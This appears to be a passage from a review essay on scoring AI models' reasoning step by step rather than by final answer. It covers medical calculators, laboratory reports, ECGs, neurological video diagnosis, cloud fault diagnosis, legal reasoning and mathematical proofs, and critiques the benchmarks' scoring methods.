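A reasoning step can contribute to an answer without being indispensable, so the results of deleting evidence are easy to overinterpret. A patient with left bundle branch block has several findings that support the diagnosis, and a cardiologist who missed one would usually reach the same diagnosis from the rest. Afolabi and colleagues required each reasoning step to quote a phrase from the question, then blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. *Measuring and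 curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed steps from models' reasoning on 486 medical questions, and removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time.

Afolabi and colleagues also found that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, which the team takes as likely evidence that the explanations were unfaithful. But the models had answered only 8 to 14 of the 100 questions wrongly, so the correction rate is based on very few cases. The models were probably also least certain about those questions, and almost any change to the wording might have led them to choose another option.

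Passing a script shows only that the model can perform the steps on request, which again leaves open whether its diagnosis depends on them. An evaluator could test this by editing the recording, for example by stretching the PR interval from 160 to 240 ms and changing nothing else. A model that diagnoses first-degree AV block from the interval should then change both its measurement and its diagnosis. If only the measurement changes, the model can read the interval but doesn't use it. If only the diagnosis changes, something in the recording has affected the answer without appearing in the stated reasoning.

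## Diagnosis from records, calculations and questioning the patient

In much of diagnosis, a doctor reads written values in a clinic note or blood results rather than a tracing or scan. Perception then means finding the right value among many and reading it with its unit and date. When the record lacks a needed fact, the doctor has to decide what to ask or which test to order. The tests based on ECGs and X-rays leave out this step because they provide the evidence at the start.

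### Formulas, values and arithmetic

Doctors use calculators to estimate quantities such as kidney function or stroke risk from a patient's data. A benchmark called MedCalc-Bench gives a model a patient note and a question based on one of 55 such calculators, and it accepts any final number within 5% of the reference answer. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, rescored the same task with four checks:

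1. The formula must be the right one, with its coefficients and units.
2. The model must take every value the formula needs from the note. One missing or wrong value fails the step.
3. Each arithmetic operation must be valid for the formula and values the model used.
4. The final answer must match the reference.

The accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 62.7% to 43.6% when an answer had to pass every check to count as correct. About three in ten of the answers accepted under the old rule failed the new one.

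One of those answers concerns a man with very high blood glucose (527) and a measured sodium of 127. High glucose draws water into the blood, which dilutes the sodium, so doctors correct the measured sodium upwards.

reference: 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2

model: 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4

The model used the wrong coefficient and did not subtract 100, and the two errors partly cancelled. MedCalc-Bench accepted any answer within 5% of the correct one, from 130.4 to 144.1. This tolerance is loose because most of the answer is the 127 already given in the note. The correction is only 10.2, and the answer could be off by 6.9 in either direction. With the rest of the formula right, any coefficient from 0.008 to 0.040 would have passed.

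The 19-point drop for GPT-4o reflects two changes, because Wang and colleagues also tightened the tolerance on the final number. They describe a limit of 0.005 for answers with two decimals, but in their published instructions they tell the judge model to accept rounding to the nearest whole number. They also removed 108 of the 1,048 original cases because the references were faulty. In dozens of these, the upper and lower limits of the accepted range were reversed, so no answer could pass.

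To locate the failures, they calculated two figures for each step:

conditional correctness = cases right up to and including this step / cases right up to the step before

first-error rate = failed cases in which this step fails first / all failed cases

They then tested a system that looks up the formula in a library and has the model write Python code for the arithmetic. In one comparison, with a model that was apparently GPT-4o-mini, judging by the scores, accuracy was 64.7% with the lookup and 25.6% without it. Without the lookup, the model got the formula right in only 46% of cases, and 72% of all failures began with a wrong formula. Classifying failures by their first error gives more weight to early steps, because a case with both a wrong formula and a misread value counts only as a formula failure. Even so, choosing the formula is clearly a problem for a model that gets it wrong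 in more than half of cases.

Supplying the formula also helped Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, read the note. The number of wrongly extracted values fell from 301 to 213, probably because a formula lists the values to look for. With both the formula and the code, formula errors fell from 757 to 170 and arithmetic errors from 426 to 74, but 237 extraction errors remained, making extraction the most common source of error.

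The choice of judge affects where the failures seem to lie. When the model did its own arithmetic, a DeepSeek judge attributed the first error to the arithmetic in 32% of failures, while GPT-4.1 did so in 7%. A developer who relied on a single judge could easily try to fix the wrong step.

### From a laboratory report to a guideline

The sodium question names the equation to use, so the model has to remember the formula but not choose it. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 365 real laboratory reports with some background on the patient, but didn't state the clinical problem. Physicians had broken each expected response into small criteria, each worth a set number of points, and linked every medical claim to a passage in a guideline or textbook. The criteria belong to six stages.

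One of the published cases concerns the risk of liver fibrosis, or scarring. Suppose the patient is 60, with a platelet count of 120 and values of 80 and 64 for the liver enzymes AST and ALT (invented figures). A score called FIB-4 combines them:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT) = (60 × 80) / (120 × 8) = 5.0

A value above 2.67 commonly counts as a high risk of advanced fibrosis.

| Stage | What the response should contain in this case | Mean score, ten models |
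|---|---|---|
| Information identification | The high AST and the low platelet count | 0.770 |
| Calculation | A FIB-4 of 5.0 | 0.392 |
| Evidence matching | The rule about 2.67 and the guideline it comes from | 0.165 |
| Evidence application | The conclusion that this patient is at high risk | 0.366 |
| Recommendation | A scan of liver stiffness, or a referral | 0.160 |
| Critical errors | No serious mistake, such as treating an untested value as measured | 0.955 |

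Evidence matching corresponds to criterion selection. The FIB-4 limit, like the 200 ms limit for first-degree AV block, turns an observation into evidence for a diagnosis. In the ECG test, the model is told which diagnosis to check, so it selects the criterion first and then looks for the finding. Here it is given no diagnosis, so it has to work from the abnormal values to the relevant rule.

The score of 0.165 probably understates how often the models chose the right rule. To earn the points, a response had to state the rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline or consensus statement, but the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. Every model scored higher on applying the evidence than on matching it, which would be strange if the matching score measured selection alone, because a model can hardly apply a rule correctly without selecting it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge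 that a response could reach the right conclusion and still lose the points for attribution. They didn't test physicians, so it is unknown how many doctors would have named a guideline without being asked.

The application score doesn't depend on naming a source in this way, yet at 0.366 it is still less than half the score for identifying information. Lack of knowledge can't easily explain the gap, because the same ten models each got between 311 and 318 right on 319 multiple-choice questions about guideline recommendations, although those questions named the guideline.

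The stage scores also show differences between models that rank next to each other overall. Two medical systems, OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4, came first and second on the laboratory reports. OpenEvidence led largely because it did well at calculation (0.624) and applying rules (0.702). At evidence matching, no model beat Baichuan-M4 (0.344), yet it came last at identifying information (0.583) and at making recommendations (0.082).

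Recommendations were as weak as matching, but the score partly rewards thoroughness. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for shorter or longer responses, the overall score rose by about 0.06 for every extra 1,000 characters. A longer response lists more follow-up tests, so it is more likely to include the ones the physicians wanted. The high score for critical errors can also mislead, because it measures only whether a response avoids specific mistakes, and a vague response can avoid many of them.

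### A diagnosis for each stage of the work-up

A doctor usually learns about a patient gradually and revises the diagnosis along the way. *ASCENT* divides questions from the US medical licensing exam into the sections of a hospital record: main complaint, history, physical examination, laboratory results, imaging and other tests. This produces 3,078 stepwise problems, 305 of them reserved for testing. At each step, the model receives the new findings, the earlier findings, and the physician's diagnosis and reasons from each earlier step. It then has to name the disorders to suspect at that point.

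The correct answer depends on how much is known. Early on it may be as broad as "respiratory disorder", and a model that answers "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" is marked as too specific, even if the patient turns out to have it. In the ECG test, the equivalent of a broad answer is saying that further findings are required. This scoring penalises lucky early guesses, which a score for the final diagnosis can't do.

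| Model | First step | Second step | Third step onwards | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

*F1 scores when the model names only the suspected disorders.*

*ASCENT* attributes the low scores at the first step to sparse evidence. They may also be low because the first step is the only one where the model isn't given a physician's diagnosis. When a new finding isn't decisive, the reference answer keeps the previous diagnosis, so a model can sometimes score by copying the one it was given. Scoring a program that always copies would show how much of the later steps' scores copying could explain.

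DeepSeek-R1, which placed second, had an advantage because it had drafted the reference steps for 558 of the 1,238 exam questions. The physician-led review left 57% of those drafts unchanged.

The missing diagnosis at the first step also makes it doubtful that earlier mistakes fully explain o3-mini's collapse when it had to work from its own previous answers. Its score was already down to 0.14 at that step, where there is no earlier diagnosis to get wrong. In another experiment, on 75 cases, replacing the physician's latest diagnosis with one that was too broad, too specific or unrelated lowered o3-mini's score by at most 0.05, so its own wrong diagnoses shouldn't cause a collapse either. Mistakes probably do carry over, but some other difference in the set-up, such as the prompt, may account for much of the fall.

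Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center that used real emergency cases. The researchers graded an OpenAI model's diagnosis at three points between triage and hospital admission. Across the study's experiments, the model matched and often outperformed doctors. Grading at several points shows how early a diagnosis becomes correct, but not whether the reasons for it were sound.

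### Seeing the patient, then asking for evidence

In *ASCENT*, the next finding arrives whether or not the model would have thought to look for it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAMICDX*, make the model seek the evidence itself. They took 71 short videos of patients with neurological signs, such as tremor or drooping eyelids, from published case reports with confirmed diagnoses. The test has two stages:

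1. The model sees frames from the video, describes the sign and lists possible causes.
2. In a separate consultation that starts from the video, it asks all its questions about the patient's history in one turn, orders all its tests in the next, and then gives a diagnosis.

Another AI model answers from a fixed chart, so every tested model draws on the same evidence. For each case, annotators marked the decisive results, the ones that support the diagnosis or rule out an alternative. The score for seeking evidence is

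coverage = decisive results the model obtained / all decisive results

In an invented case, a man has chorea (irregular, flowing movements), and the decisive result is a positive genetic test for Huntington's disease. If the model describes a tremor, the error is in perception. If it identifies chorea but orders only a brain scan, the error is in criterion selection. If it orders the genetic test and still gives another diagnosis, the error is in the final decision.

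The models were poor at the first stage. They recognised at most 15.5% to 32.4% of the signs, depending on the model. Even when they named the sign correctly, the true cause appeared in their list only 19% of the time. The table shows how accurate the final diagnosis was under four conditions.

| | No video | Video | Clinician's description of the sign | Video and decisive test results | Coverage with video |
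|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23.9% | 46.5% | 69.0% | 93.0% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 33.8% | 35.2% | 73.2% | 20.3% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 8.5% | 22.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% | 16.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 9.9% | 25.4% | 57.7% | 83.1% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 2.8% | 22.5% | 29.6% | 81.7% | 16.3% |
| One neurologist | – | 35.2% | – | – | 18.5% |

The last two accuracy columns show results with oracle replacements. Replacing what the model saw with a clinician's description raised accuracy by 1.4 to 32.4 points over the video alone. Replacing the tests the model chose with the decisive ones raised accuracy by 39.4 to 59.2 points. Li and colleagues conclude that seeking evidence is the bottleneck.

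The comparison is biased in that direction, however, because a positive test for Huntington's disease nearly settles the diagnosis, while "irregular, flowing movements" fits many causes. The large gain shows that the models can usually interpret conclusive results. It is weaker evidence that choosing tests is a bigger problem than seeing the sign, since a model that saw the sign clearly might also have ordered better tests. GPT-5.6-luna did order better tests when given the clinician's description, raising its coverage from 28.9% to 50.8%.

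A second experiment avoids part of this problem by swapping material between two of the model's own consultations. Li and colleagues replayed the final turn of a consultation with video but inserted the test results from one without it, which lowered accuracy by an average of 12.1 points. Inserting the history instead lowered it by only 0.3 points, and showing the frames again at the final turn added 3.1. The video therefore helped mainly by leading the model to choose better tests.

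Some of that benefit comes from how the researchers built the charts. A case report lists only the tests its doctors ran, so in a chart based on it alone, any test with a result would point towards the diagnosis. To prevent this, annotators or an AI model that knew the diagnosis filled in plausible results for the other tests. When Li and colleagues neutralised these invented results, the advantage of having the video shrank from 14.9 to 10.1 points.

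The tiny effect of the history doesn't show that questioning patients is pointless either. A real patient could have answered many of the models' questions, but the chart returns "unknown" for anything the case report doesn't document, and the reports covered few of those questions.

The task is hard even for the neurologist, who recognised only 9.9% of the signs from the clips alone and judged 22 of the 71 clips unidentifiable. Yet in the full consultation the neurologist reached 35.2% accuracy, second only to GPT-5.6-luna, and used fewer questions and tests than any model. The neurologist's coverage was just 18.5%, perhaps because the score credits only evidence that the original doctors documented, so a sensible test does not count if they never ran it.

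Longer lists of possible causes made some models more accurate, but not always because the added causes were relevant. Li and colleagues searched the medical literature for causes of the sign each model had described. Adding these to the model's own list raised the share of lists containing the true cause from under 10% to over 60%, and two of the five models became clearly more accurate. But adding an equally long list of causes for a different kind of sign also raised accuracy compared with the model's own short list. Only MiMo-v2.5 benefited from the retrieved causes themselves. For most models, a longer list may simply have prompted a wider set of tests.

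### An accuracy of 83% without the steps

Li and colleagues scored each part of a consultation, so they can say where it failed. MAI-DxO, a system in which AI models question a simulated patient, order tests and settle on a diagnosis, has a much better-known result but no such breakdown. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced the result, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians working alone scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

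*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The system received two or three sentences about the patient. A second AI model, the gatekeeper, had the full case and provided a finding only when the system requested it. If the published case lacked a requested test, the gatekeeper generated a plausible result. A third model compared the final diagnosis with the published one.

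The evaluation scores accuracy and cost. It records what the system asked for and estimates the price of the tests, but doesn't mark any question, test or interim diagnosis as right or wrong. Cost is the closest it comes to measuring a step. In the 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 was right in 78.6% of cases at an average cost of $7,850, while a version of MAI-DxO was right in 79.9% at $2,397, with far less testing. Physicians were right in 20% of cases and spent $2,963 per case, more than MAI-DxO, so lower spending doesn't explain their lower accuracy. The cost score can't show whether they chose the wrong tests or misinterpreted the right ones.

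A staged score could settle that by splitting the accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = (share of cases with the decisive evidence × accuracy with it) + (share without × accuracy without)

The table shows how different performances could produce the same published figures. All the numbers in the middle columns are invented.

| | Obtains decisive evidence | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Overall |
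|---|---|---|---|---|
| System, version A | 90% | 90% | 20% | 83% |
| System, version B | 60% | 100% | 57.5% | 83% |
| Physicians, version A | 40% | 75% | 10% | 36% |
| Physicians, version B | 90% | 40% | 0% | 36% |

Version B of the system would be worrying because it often names a rare disease without the evidence for it. It might have seen the published case in training. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases separate partly to check for this, but a correct diagnosis without the decisive test would be a more direct warning sign. Physicians would need help choosing tests under version A and interpreting them under version B. Physicians with reference works scored 14 points higher than those without, which suggests that missing knowledge caused some of the errors, provided the two groups were comparable.

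Much of the material needed to score each stage separately already exists. One component of the 2025 version of MAI-DxO kept a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updated it after each finding. An evaluator could check when the correct diagnosis first entered that list. Doctors could also mark the decisive tests in each case, as Li and colleagues' annotators did, and the evaluator could then give the results of those tests to both the system and the physicians.

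Even a full breakdown would not test image perception, because the gatekeeper replies in words. If the system orders a chest scan, it receives a written finding. A system could therefore reach 83% accuracy on these cases without being able to measure a PR interval.

### The weakest step in text and in images

On ECGs, Gemini-3-Flash chose the right criterion 96% of the time but often failed to find or measure the evidence. The pattern was reversed on laboratory reports, where the mean score was 0.770 for identifying the relevant information and 0.165 for matching it to a rule. Getting the formula right was also the weakest step in the calculator test until the researchers supplied the formula.

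The tests differ in more than the type of evidence, so the results may not mean that models find evidence more easily in text and choose criteria more easily for images. Oh and colleagues give the model a list of criteria to choose from, while Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues expect it to produce the rule itself. When Zhao and colleagues offered options, in their guideline questions, all ten models scored at least 97%. Criterion selection may therefore be easy with a list and hard without one, whatever form the evidence takes.

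The reports also make perception easier. A laboratory prints the normal range beside each result, so a model can spot an abnormal value by comparing the two. An ECG printed with "PR interval 240 ms (normal 120–200)" would be just as easy to read. The videos provide neither kind of help, and on them the models were weak both at recognising the sign and at choosing the tests.

An evaluator could separate the two explanations by changing one feature at a time. Asking for the ECG criterion without a list would show whether models can still produce it, and removing the normal ranges from the laboratory reports would show how much of the 0.770 depends on them.

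## The same division outside medicine

Engineers, lawyers and mathematicians also apply rules to the facts of a case, and evaluators in these fields have begun to score the steps separately. Ordinary images are the simplest case because the rule is often trivial. To say how many legs a pig in a picture has, a model only has to see the legs and count them.

### Seeing, thinking and using

Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, divide an answer about an image into three abilities. Seeing means finding the evidence, thinking means reasoning correctly from it, and using means letting the answer depend on it. They tested two fairly small models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, with two extra tasks:

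1. The model draws a box around every instance of the object in question. It has seen the evidence if the boxes lie on the object or, for counting questions, if their number is right.
2. The model answers the original question from a correct written description instead of the image. A right answer shows that it can reason from the evidence.

These results and the original answer place each case in one of five outcomes. The table shows how often each outcome occurred for Qwen on three sets of questions.

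| Outcome | Boxes | Answer from description | Original answer | Removed objects | Small objects | Edited counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Right | – | Right | 75.4% | 22.5% | 2.1% |
| Right without seeing | Wrong | – | Right | 10.7% | 36.6% | 2.1% |
| Seen but not used | Right | Right | Wrong | 2.1% | 2.6% | 26.5% |
| Thinking error | Right | Wrong | Wrong | – | – | 0.0% |
| Seeing error | Wrong | – | Wrong | 11.8% | 38.2% | 69.3% |

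*Ding and colleagues used written descriptions only for the edited counts. In the other two sets, "seen but not used" would include any thinking errors.*

The edited counts come from pictures of familiar things with the wrong number of parts, such as an animal with an extra leg. Qwen drew the right number of boxes on 28.6% of these pictures, yet 93% of its answers to those same pictures were wrong.

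"Right without seeing" is a less reliable category. On the small objects, InternVL drew correct boxes in only 0.5% of cases but answered 52.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.1% without the image. It must have got more information from the image than its boxes suggest. A model can use visual evidence that it fails to locate, and this may be true of some grounding failures on ECGs.

The outcomes help predict which repair will work. When Qwen had drawn the box for a small object incorrectly, a more detailed version of the image raised its accuracy from 49.0% to 77.6%, while written reasoning barely changed it, at 48.3%. On geometry problems that Qwen couldn't solve from a written version, reasoning raised accuracy from 32.3% to 68.2%, while more image detail raised it only to 34.1%.

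### Two pictures and one question

To measure use, Ding and colleagues compare two versions of an image that differ in the evidence, such as a normal pig and one with an extra leg. The question is the same for both, so any habit of answering "four" applies equally to both. They count only the pairs in which the model's own boxes change:

use = pairs in which the boxes and the answer both change / pairs in which the boxes change

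Suppose a model draws four boxes on the normal pig and five on the edited one, but answers "four" both times. It has detected the extra leg but not used it in its answer. The calculation doesn't require the correct answer, because it compares the model's outputs only with each other. It also counts any change in the answer, so a model that switched from "four" to "three" would be scored as using the extra leg.

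When the edit removed an object from a photograph, Qwen's answer changed in 92.2% of the pairs where its boxes changed. For the edited counts, its answer changed in only 10.9% of such pairs.

Replacing the edited pictures with a plain grey image changed 94.6% of Qwen's answers, but this simpler control doesn't prove that Qwen counted what the pictures showed. The model gave the familiar number for 75.9% of the edited pictures and rarely gave it without an image. Recognising a pig seems to trigger the answer "four", however many legs the picture shows. Likewise, a drop in accuracy without the ECG doesn't show that a model uses the intervals it can measure.

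Qwen used its perception more when its own boxes appeared in the prompt before the question. Its use of perception on the edited counts rose to 60.9%, and its accuracy with the more detailed images rose from 8.1% to 29.8%. InternVL's use also rose, from 24.6% to 62.3%, but its accuracy didn't improve because its boxes were usually wrong. The boxes lowered Qwen's accuracy when it had drawn one where an object had been before the edit. It answered 46.7% of those questions correctly without the boxes in its prompt and none with them. A diagnostic model that always followed its own measurements would likewise repeat every misreading in its diagnosis.

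Medical benchmarks seldom measure whether a model uses what it sees. Oh and colleagues test seeing with questions about waves and intervals, and they test thinking by supplying the correct history before the final decision. Neither test shows whether the model's initial diagnosis depended on what it could see. Pairing each ECG with an edited copy would test this.

### Faults in computer systems

Large online services consist of many small programs that call each other, so a fault in one program often shows up in another. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, describe a payment program whose new release keeps filling its memory. Payments slow down, the checkout program keeps retrying, and the extra traffic slows the service enough to set off an alert. The alert is a symptom of the faulty release. Restarting the payment program may help for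 a while, but the problem will keep coming back until an engineer withdraws the release.

Engineers distinguish between detecting a fault, locating the component and naming the cause. AIOpsLab, a benchmark for AI agents, has separate tasks for these stages and for repair. According to *AOI* (2026), there are 32 tasks for detection, 28 for location, 13 for the cause and 13 for repair. OpenRCA requires the time of the fault, the component and the reason, but it grades only the final answer, as Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*.

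Cai and colleagues also score whether an agent cites the right evidence. In their larger dataset, three engineers independently reviewed the expected evidence for each of 400 faults, and a senior engineer settled disagreements. The score combines four parts:

score = 100 × (0.4 × location + 0.4 × fault type + 0.1 × evidence + 0.1 × brevity)

An agent that always names the right component and fault type in a short answer, but cites none of the expected evidence, would score 90. Reporting the parts separately shows that the evidence is missing, which a ranking by total score mostly hides.

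*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks the path from cause to symptom. It uses faults that researchers introduced deliberately, so the cause is known and its effects can be traced forward. On average, 11 models named at least one faulty program in 76.0% of cases but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%, so about a fifth of the answers that named a faulty program lacked a verified path. The models found the exact set of causes in only 20.7% of cases.

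### A service that reaches no program

Requiring a single path would penalise an engineer who found the same facts in a different way, so *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes the accepted alternatives in its scoring. The benchmark contains 754 faults in two online systems. The researchers caused each fault in a running system and saved the results of the available checks, so every agent can investigate the same incident in its own order.

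One case concerns a currency converter in an online shop. The shop runs on Kubernetes, which sends requests to every running copy of a program whose labels match a list called the selector. Here the selector requires the labels "currencyservice" and "production", but the copies lack the second label. Requests therefore reach no copy at all. Four facts can count as evidence:

- *M*₁: the service has no copies to send requests to.
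- *M*₂: the selector requires both labels.
- *M*₃: the running copies lack the label "production".
- *M*₄: the configuration file shows the selector and the copies' labels together.

The evidence is complete when the agent has established

*M*₁ and [*M*₄ or (*M*₂ and *M*₃)]

The scoring averages the parts joined by "and" and takes the better of the parts joined by "or". An agent that checks the list of copies and the selector but never looks at the labels scores (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Its diagnosis can still be right, as it was in all three investigations that Wang and colleagues use to illustrate the scoring.

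The combined results for GPT-5 on the smaller of the two systems show how often this happens.

| | Evidence complete | Evidence incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | about 35% | 33% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 4% | about 28% |

Nearly half of GPT-5's correct diagnoses therefore lacked some of the required evidence. GPT-5 also identified the faulty component more often (86% of cases) than the type of fault (69%).

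Wang and colleagues checked whether evidence seemed to be missing because their scoring had overlooked valid routes. In 100 correct but incomplete investigations by three models, they found a valid route outside the formula in only 5%. In 73%, the agent stopped at a revealing error message or event without tracing its source, and in 22% it guessed from ambiguous evidence.

Stopping at a revealing clue can be reasonable. In a similar case, an agent saw that "shippingservice" had no copies and that its selector was set to "shipping_service", and it correctly reported a mismatch without checking the labels. An experienced engineer might infer the same from the stray underscore, but would still need to check the labels before changing anything.

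A small model, Qwen3-14B, more often had the opposite problem. In 21.7% of cases on the same system, it collected all the required evidence but still gave a wrong diagnosis.

Researchers who introduce a fault deliberately know what they broke, so the correct answer is unusually certain. But Zhao and colleagues regard results on such faults as evidence of how systems compare, not of how they would behave when failures arise on their own. *Cloud-OpsBench* also keeps only faults that cause visible symptoms, and real systems can fail in ways nobody thought to introduce.

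### Rules, facts and arguments in law

Lawyers often divide an argument into issue, rule, application and conclusion, a scheme known as IRAC. LegalBench, an early benchmark for language models, has separate tasks for each of these steps (*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, 2025). In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) object that these tasks test the steps on unrelated material. A model may recall one rule and apply another without being able to do both in the same case.

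Yu and colleagues instead compare a model's analysis of 1,389 Chinese documents on insider trading with an expert breakdown that averages 43 items per document. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, matched 72% of the items. As in other comparisons with a list of expert steps, a model can add a false statement without lowering its score.

IRAC has no separate step for establishing the facts. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls this the scheme's missing F and notes that a model cannot learn from legal texts whether someone was in a certain place at a certain time. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores facts separately. In one of its cases, a couple divorces on paper but continues to live together, and the question is who owns some lottery winnings. The tested model correctly concludes that each owns half.

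| Part of the answer | Points | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 10 of 10 | Nothing |
| Facts | 10 of 20 | Among other things, why they divorced: to qualify to buy a home |
| Analysis | 24 of 30 | Among other things, a possible misunderstanding behind a receipt |
| Statutes | 5 of 20 | Among others, the article on dividing shared property |

The total is 49 out of 80. A judge model without the list of expected points scored the same answer at 76.5. Shi and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the difference, so the gap may be smaller in other cases.

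Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, measured a failure between knowing a rule and applying it. China's Civil Code replaced several older laws in 2021, but the old law generally still governs earlier events. If someone guaranteed a debt in 2016 and the dispute reached court in 2023, the model usually has to apply the law of 2016. Huang and colleagues took the facts from real judgments and treated the provisions cited by the courts as the reference answers. Their score is

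provisions cited in the correct version / all provisions cited by the model or the court

If the court cites two old provisions, and the model cites one correctly but gives the new version of the other, the score is 1/2.

Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all scored above 0.70 when the new law applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Yet when shown a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or an earlier law, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about which law governs which events.

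Both knowledge tests are easier than the real task. The question about a provision has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%, and it draws attention to the version. A court case gives no such cue that the date matters. Adding a brief hint that it does raised Gemini-3.1-Pro's score on old-law cases from at most 0.15 to about 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting rose only from 0.014 to 0.113, so overlooking the date can't fully explain the low scores. As with the pigs, a habit seems to override the model's knowledge, though here that knowledge is of a rule rather than of something the model was shown.

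### Proof steps and perceptual steps

A wrong step can produce a right answer in mathematics too. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method also reduces 13/34 to 1/4, which is wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) identifies these false positives as the main weakness of checking only final answers, and reports that a grading model learned more from labels on individual steps than from labels on final answers. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models still often reach correct answers to olympiad problems through flawed reasoning.

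A reader can reject the crossed-out sixes without making any observations, because the validity of a proof step depends only on the statements before it and the rules of inference. If a mathematician writes the proof in a formal language, a computer can check every step. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem.

A checker has to compare a perceptual step such as "the PR interval is 240 ms" with the recording, so judges that read only the text miss errors in such steps. The checker can verify the next step, from 240 ms to "prolonged", by logic alone once it knows the limit.

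Proofs can in principle be checked by logic, but this isn't always easy because most are written in ordinary language. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a model grading without a reference solution or other aids overrated weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points on a seven-point scale. Of the 20 largest disagreements, 80% involved polished proofs with basic logical errors. Graders must also decide how much a proof may leave out. Human judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) were told to allow a small, easily fixed calculation error but to reject a proof that calls a non-obvious step trivial.

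Mathematics problems with diagrams also test perception. If a model describes a 40-degree angle as 50 degrees, every later step may be valid and the answer still wrong. With written reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 75.9% of Ding and colleagues' geometry problems from a correct written version, 72.5% from the image and 60.3% from its own description of the figure. The higher score from the image than from the description suggests that much of the loss occurred when the model put the figure into words, so an evaluator who relies on a written description may underestimate the model's perception.

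### How the fields compare

How well staged scoring works depends on whether the rules are written down, whether someone can measure the evidence independently, and whether several chains of reasoning are valid.

| Field | Written rules? | Independent evidence? | Several valid chains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs and chest X-rays | Mostly, though researchers had to write some for X-rays | Yes for intervals and widths, less so for hazy patches | Yes |
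| Everyday images | Rarely needed | Yes, by counting or editing | Seldom for simple questions |
| Computer faults | Often for settings, less for slow performance | Yes, from saved checks and deliberate faults | Yes |
| Law | Yes, but lawyers dispute their meaning | Often not, when it depends on witnesses | Yes, sometimes with different conclusions |
| Mathematics | Yes | Not needed unless there is a diagram | Yes |

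Written rules help most when people agree on what they mean. A PR interval of 240 ms exceeds 200 ms on any reading of the guideline, but two courts can interpret the same statute differently. A legal reference answer is therefore often one of several defensible solutions. The three judge models in *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, compare each essay with a reference solution but may give credit for a different argument if it is legally sound. This is fairer to unusual answers, but it makes the score depend on how accurately the models assess legal arguments.

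Diagnosing computer faults resembles ECG diagnosis most closely. Researchers can deliberately cause the computer fault they want to test but not a patient's heart condition, although an evaluator can edit a recording. The "and/or" formula from *Cloud-OpsBench* could apply to ECGs more directly. For first-degree AV block, an evaluator could require both a prolonged PR interval and a QRS complex after every P wave, and accept the interval from any lead in which the P wave is clear.

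The formula needs a record of what the model looked at. An agent investigating a computer system has to request each piece of evidence, so its requests provide that record. A vision-language model usually receives the whole ECG at once, which leaves no such record. An evaluator could create one by hiding the tracing and having the model request one lead or measurement at a time. The list of requests would work much like an eye tracker's record of a radiologist's gaze. It would also have the same weakness, since a model can request the right lead and still fail to use what it shows.
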